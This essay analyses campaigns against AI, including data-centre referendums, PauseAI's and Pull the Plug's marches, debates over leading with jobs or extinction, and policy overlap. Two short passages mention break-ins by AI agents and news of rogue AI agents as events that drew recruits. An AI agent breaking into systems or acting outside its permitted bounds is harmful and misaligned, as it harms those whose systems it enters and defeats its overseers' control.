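Local campaigners have some advantages that PauseAI lacks. A council or a referendum can stop the building they oppose. Where local law allows, residents can force a vote by collecting enough valid signatures, but a company or a government can ignore an online petition to freeze AI. Voting also takes much less effort than marching. Many people were at the polls anyway for the midterm elections, so the results show wide agreement but not much commitment. The people who spent their evenings collecting signatures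 showed more commitment than those who only voted.

Whether opposition to data centres counts as AI activism depends on whether one looks at its effects or its motives. A limit on data centres restricts AI in effect, because companies need them to train and run their models. The effect may be small, since a developer who loses in one county can apply in the next. To learn voters' motives, one could ask whether they would also oppose an aluminium smelter that used as much electricity and water. Those who said yes would be objecting to a large industrial site nearby. One could also ask whether they would accept the data centre if its owner paid for the power lines and recycled the water. Someone who fears that AI will cause extinction or mass unemployment should still say no.

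Neither question appears on the ballot. The reported complaints suggest that most voters would pass the smelter test and accept a cleaner, cheaper data centre, or at least object to it less. But people who oppose AI itself could still decide a close vote. In a hypothetical example, a town rejects a data centre by 520 votes to 480, with 460 of the opponents voting because of bills and water and 60 because of AI. Without those 60 votes, the opponents would have lost, even though reporters would be right to call the result a revolt over bills.

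Fear of losing work to AI doesn't appear among the main complaints. Jobs may even have helped supporters of data centres, because the projects bring construction work. Some voters may still have had automation in mind without mentioning it to a reporter. Researchers could look for this by comparing precincts in the same county with similar bills, incomes, politics and distance from the site. If fear of automation mattered, precincts with more office workers in occupations exposed to AI should have voted more heavily against data centres. Researchers would still need to ask individual voters, because the extra votes might not have come from the exposed workers.

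Opposition to data centres and opposition to AI in general overlap at street protests. Marchers in London complained about data centres, and so did protesters at the walkout to freeze AI. Social Change Lab found that environmental harm did most to increase people's willingness to act, which fits both the ballots and the protesters' placards. People who join a campaign over a local water supply may later come to oppose AI more generally, as many activists in other movements changed their views after meeting people already involved. So far this is only a possibility, and probably not all voters who oppose data centres would support a pause on AI.

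### What brought people out

No systematic survey of AI protesters' motives seems to exist. Before its message trial, Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund proposal that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) compares disputes over AI, including a revolt by Google employees over a military contract, the 2023 pause letter and an earlier hunger strike by Reichstadter. It classifies the outcomes and how the targets defended themselves, but not why individuals joined.

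Researchers have a standard method for surveying protesters. At a march, they approach people at fixed intervals, such as every tenth person in every fifth row, so that interviewers can't choose whoever looks friendly. They ask a few questions on the spot and hand over a longer questionnaire to return later. They use the short interviews to check whether people who returned the questionnaire differ from those who didn't. Surveys of this kind at Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London found many first-time protesters, though most participants were highly educated, middle class and left-wing. AI marches are small enough for a few volunteers to approach everyone.

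Until someone does this, the evidence consists of speeches, placards and interviews, all of which can mislead. Organisers choose the speakers before they know who will come, so neither Kent's speech in London about App Store prices nor PauseAI's speeches about extinction show why people marched. Placards are somewhat better evidence when people make their own, and the illustrator's six hours of work on a flag suggest real anger about theft. But many protesters carry signs that someone handed them, and photographers prefer the funny or striking ones.

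Interviews are the most direct evidence of why people march, but reporters conduct too few of them. Transformer's account of the London march quotes or describes four marchers, apart from the organisers. If a third of the 300 marchers had come mainly because of extinction, a reporter who picked four at random would miss all of them about one time in five. Reporters also look for variety rather than choosing at random, so an article with an illustrator, a musician and a computer scientist can make a crowd seem more evenly mixed than it was.

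Surveys usually ask people what worries them about AI, which is a different question from why they came to a protest. A student may worry about entry-level jobs, as many students do, but have joined a walkout because a friend was organising it. That friendship would explain why the student came when an equally worried classmate didn't. A good survey would ask people who invited them and what they had protested about before, as well as what they feared.

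To show which message brings people to a march, a survey would also have to include people who were invited but stayed at home. If 40 per cent of marchers named jobs as their main reason for coming, but 70 per cent of everyone invited worried most about jobs, then people worried most about jobs would have been less likely than the others to come. Organisers who keep lists of the people they invite could make this comparison by sending the same short questionnaire to those who came and those who didn't.

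## The argument among campaigners over which message to lead with

Campaigners have learned things that pollsters haven't by trying these messages on people who were free to walk away. But they rarely keep figures, many are raising money for the strategy they defend, and most joined because one of the messages had persuaded them. Their accounts are good evidence of what a campaign tried, but weaker evidence of why it succeeded or failed.

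Campaigners disagree about policy as well as persuasion. Some believe that protecting jobs and artists also makes AI safer, so they can recruit people on those grounds without much worry. Others think existential risks need different laws, and they have to consider whether the new recruits will campaign for those laws.

### Starting with harms people can see

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risk. In July 2026, a technology founder new to AI safety developed that argument in an online essay. The founder reasoned that lobbyists have most influence while a policy is technical and few voters notice it, and lose it once the issue can decide elections. By the founder's count, over 800 American community groups were already organising against data centres. In a small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures had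 stopped a data centre.

The founder's main precedent is the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. The campaign began with one kind of content on one kind of website and contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers over online platforms. The government later extended the Act to AI chatbots. In California, anger over the misuse of Facebook data led to a privacy law that about twenty other states have copied. On this view, a visible harm leads governments to create a regulator, and an organised public then keeps the law in force long enough for governments to widen it.

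These laws expanded but stayed close to their original subject, and none concerned job losses or artists' pay. A regulator that checks chatbots for danger to children could learn to check them for other dangers, but an agency that collects royalties for illustrators has no reason to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The founder concedes that the overlap with frontier safety is the least proven part of the argument.

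The essay also makes a stronger case for leading with data centres or children than with jobs. It relies on Social Change Lab's trial, in which messages about job loss did much better than messages about extinction but much worse than those about environmental harm.

### One demand, many motives

PauseAI US has described itself as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training, whatever their reason. Its members include artists worried about copyright and lost work, actors in SAG-AFTRA who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Most of its leaders fear extinction above all. This approach is attractive because members don't have to persuade one another to share their concerns.

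Supporters of broad protests also argue that people who will march only beside the well informed are choosing small marches. In an online debate about PauseAI, one critic answered that a movement that welcomes everyone may pick up demands that make its original problem worse. The critic's example was environmentalists, who won many victories but also spent years fighting nuclear power, a low-carbon source of electricity. The reply was that a pause is harder to distort than a vague goal such as environmental justice, because the demand is in the organisation's name.

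Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that AI safety advocates may only get what they want by building a broader base. It also describes a small sign of what they might lose by doing so. After a rally outside Anthropic's office that March against the AI race, AI-generated coverage illustrated the event with a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". People who hear about a protest against AI may assume it is about jobs unless the organisers say otherwise.

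Before the joint London march of February 2026, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, wrote that most people in AI safety supported broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings about working with groups that don't emphasise existential risk. Miller found the organisers of Pull the Plug sincere and good to work with. PauseAI still kept its own sign-up page and demands so that its message about future AI stayed distinct.

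By the end of the year PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching separately. PauseAI called its march on 21 November the March Against AI Extinction. Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion also set out from the BBC's London headquarters for Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complains of stolen copyright, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage, and says the jobs the government promised have not appeared, but it doesn't mention extinction.

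Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts PauseAI's march at around 1,000 people and the later one at hundreds. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) reports hundreds at PauseAI's. If Mills is right, PauseAI's march overtook February's as the largest AI protest in Britain. That wouldn't show that separating helped, because the break-ins by AI agents happened between those two marches. But even the lower figure means that a march with "extinction" in its name can attract hundreds of people.

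### Saying plainly that AI could kill everyone

Soares, who gave the Harvard talk on extinction, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if campaigners seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if campaigners present it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares also thinks that campaigners who raise a milder concern than their real one waste the meeting and make listeners suspicious.

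Soares cites the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares argues that politicians mistook it for an attempt to control an ordinary young industry for some companies' benefit because its supporters played down extinction. A critic replied that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians in Washington had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares accepted that a blunter bill might have been less likely to pass, but thought it would have done more for the public debate.

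An organiser who worked at PauseAI Global, the international body, changed sides after thinking about this choice for about a year. The organiser had originally thought it efficient to recruit people with arguments other than extinction, because more people would listen to those at first. The organiser expected anyone who supported a pause to eventually become concerned about extinction too, just as some people become vegan for environmental reasons and later come to share the moral concerns.

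Winning support from artists proved harder than the organiser expected. The organiser got the people running Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but there was no uptake. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which attracted little attention. These efforts gave PauseAI nothing to build on, and the organiser was still not sure why. The organiser also came to think that success would have led PauseAI in the wrong direction.

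The organiser now believes that PauseAI should lead with the threat of extinction in everything it does, though it can still protest about current events if it connects them to that threat. For example, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. The breach was current and, in the organiser's view, beyond dispute. PauseAI used placards, speeches and a comic sketch to present extinction as a major reason to care about it, but the organiser still regarded this approach as a compromise.

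The account is believable, partly because the organiser admits to not knowing why the earlier plan failed. But it doesn't test the comparison with vegans, because nobody from the Facebook group joined and so nobody could be persuaded later. The recruiting may have failed because most members of a large Facebook group never see a given post, or because a pause on frontier models wasn't what most artists were asking for. A post about extinction might have done just as badly in the same group.

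A director of PauseAI's Australian branch, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' appeal for donations, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The branch still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. The organiser's original plan depended on such members later changing their minds, but the director didn't say how many did.

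Da Rui and Fournes argue on political grounds for organising people around the risk of catastrophe. They describe a typical politician who hears a convincing briefing on extinction and then does nothing, because no voters have written in about it. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to build a body of voters that politicians can see and count. It also wants to keep its distance from general hostility to AI and, as a reader of Transformer pointed out, rejects the label "anti-AI". Its national groups may use the PauseAI name only under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw if they stray from its position.

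Yet in 2026 PauseAI returned to a version of the plan that its organiser had given up. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. The French branch held demonstrations in three cities, recruited six partner organisations, collected over 70 personal testimonies and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. This is more than the copyright campaigns achieved. The results show that a message about jobs can get people to act, but we can't say whether the plan worked without knowing how many of them went on to worry about extinction.

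Events may matter more than either message. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK in September, after news of rogue AI agents and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Miller, who remembers two people attending the first protest, told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks". PauseAI had been giving much the same warning for three years. The surge is a good argument for having an organisation that already talks about extinction when such news breaks, but it is weaker evidence that the same message would work without that news.

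### Why critics distrust talk of extinction

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues feared that talk of extinction would distract individuals from present harms, but experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest this is unlikely. Critics also object to who gains authority from such talk. If the main danger is a future superintelligence, the people who build AI become the natural experts on it, and the testimony of a translator who has lost her clients counts for less.

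Some safety campaigners share part of this suspicion. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. A campaign that blames AI companies for risking everyone's lives is hard to dismiss as advertising for them.

Critics have a better reason for caution, which is that some safety advocates want the benefits of advanced AI in the long run. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, written when digital artists were protesting against AI pictures on the website ArtStation, sympathises with artists who will lose income but argues against an alliance with them, on the grounds that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable. One participant in a 2026 march against the AI race likewise expected AI to be good for humanity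 if it didn't kill everyone, and thought worries about its water use were foolish.

An illustrator and a campaigner worried about extinction can both support a pause today. But if researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe, the campaigner would want to restart development, while the illustrator would still have to compete with AI for work. This gives unions and artists' groups a reason to hesitate before committing their members to the campaigner's cause, even if they don't dismiss the risk of extinction.

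Relations between AI ethicists and safety advocates may be improving. *The current AI strategic landscape* reports signs that ethicists are moving towards safety concerns and that safety advocates take social problems more seriously than they used to. Better relations would make joint campaigns easier to arrange, but they wouldn't remove the disagreement about what should happen after a pause.

### Whether job and art policies make AI safer

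An invented AI company shows how far the policies overlap. Suppose it can spend $10 billion on training its next model, and that this budget triples every year. A new law makes it pay a tenth of the budget to the artists and writers whose work it uses, which leaves $9 billion for training. The company reaches its original level of spending after this delay:

delay = ln(10 ÷ 9) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.096 years, or about 35 days

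The licence fee helps artists a good deal and delays a dangerous model by five weeks. If the company can borrow the extra money, the fee causes no delay. A law that let artists refuse permission might have a larger effect on models that make pictures. But a model needs computer code more than illustrations to learn hacking, so one that can't draw could still break into other companies' systems.

A law could instead tax employers $25,000 for each worker they replace with AI. An employer who saves $50,000 a year by replacing someone would recover the tax in six months, so the tax would mainly protect people whose replacement would save little. AI companies would sell somewhat less and might have less to spend on research, but the tax would not stop them from building a more dangerous model and using it in their own laboratories.

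A national ban on new data centres would do more for safety, although the company could respond by building abroad or using its existing chips more efficiently.

A pause on frontier models would protect jobs from future AI but not from AI that already exists. Suppose existing AI could do 200 of the 1,000 office jobs in a town, and the next generation of models could do another 300. A pause would protect those 300 while it lasted, but employers could still cut the first 200.

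| Policy | Who benefits first | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees for training | Artists and writers whose work companies use | A few weeks' delay in the example, or none |
| Tax on replacing workers | Workers whose replacement would save little | Small and indirect |
| National ban on new data centres | People living near planned sites | Possibly large, unless companies build abroad |
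| Pause on frontier models | Workers whom only future models could replace | Large if it holds in every leading country |

Campaigners who say that every AI restriction helps every cause are therefore wrong, and artists have the least reason to expect that their own demands and a pause will advance each other. The example also suggests that a pause campaign recruiting workers should approach those who expect to be replaced in a few years, since people whom AI has already replaced need something else.

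### Candour towards recruits

The founder who recommended starting with everyday harms wrote that allies don't need to share campaigners' beliefs to be "strategically useful". A union member reading that might reasonably feel used. Campaigners can avoid this by saying what they want. One supporter of PauseAI suggested that they say openly that extinction is their main worry and that they would like to work with artists who have lost jobs to AI. The slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" is fairly open in this way, because it makes clear from the start that jobs are not the only concern. Campaigners would be hiding their aim if they collected signatures against layoffs and later presented them as support for a treaty on superintelligence.

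Being candid with politicians is harder. If half of a group's 200 members joined for other reasons, telling a politician that 200 voters fear extinction is misleading, even if all of them support a pause. The group could truthfully say that 200 voters want a pause and that about half of them give extinction as their main reason. That claim is less dramatic, but a politician who talks to one of the members will have no reason to doubt it.

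In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to building a movement at all. Leicht says some advocates want to channel concerns the public already has, while others want to teach people to care about AI safety. Channelling existing concerns is easier to defend when the people concerned are artists, since they have already said what they want. A critic told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco has no business deciding who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht replied that democratic engagement is clearly important, but that advocates shouldn't build it up strategically, because this harms the policy work already under way. This distinction is hard to apply, since almost every union and campaign group began with someone deciding to organise other people.

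### Parties and departures

Campaigners from rival camps agree that AI safety could suffer if it became one party's cause. The founder cites US climate policy as an example, and PauseAI chooses language and partners that it hopes people across mainstream politics will accept. A broad coalition makes that wide appeal difficult. The sign-up form for Pull the Plug's December march invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. These blocs bring experienced protesters, but they also give conservative office workers the impression that the march is probably not meant for them.

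Leading with extinction isn't a reliable way to avoid a partisan divide, since American liberals now worry about extinction more than conservatives do. Who delivers the message and which politicians adopt it may matter more than its subject.

Coalitions can also break up when one group gets what it wants. Licence fees would cost AI companies much less than a pause, so a company facing artists and safety campaigners together could pay the artists and hope they stopped campaigning. Some probably would, and reasonably, since they had asked to be paid. Others might keep campaigning because they were still angry or had made friends in the movement. No campaign seems to have published figures on how long its members stay, grouped by what first brought them in. PauseAI is better placed than most to collect them, since around two hundred people apply to volunteer every month and it could ask each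 of them why they applied.
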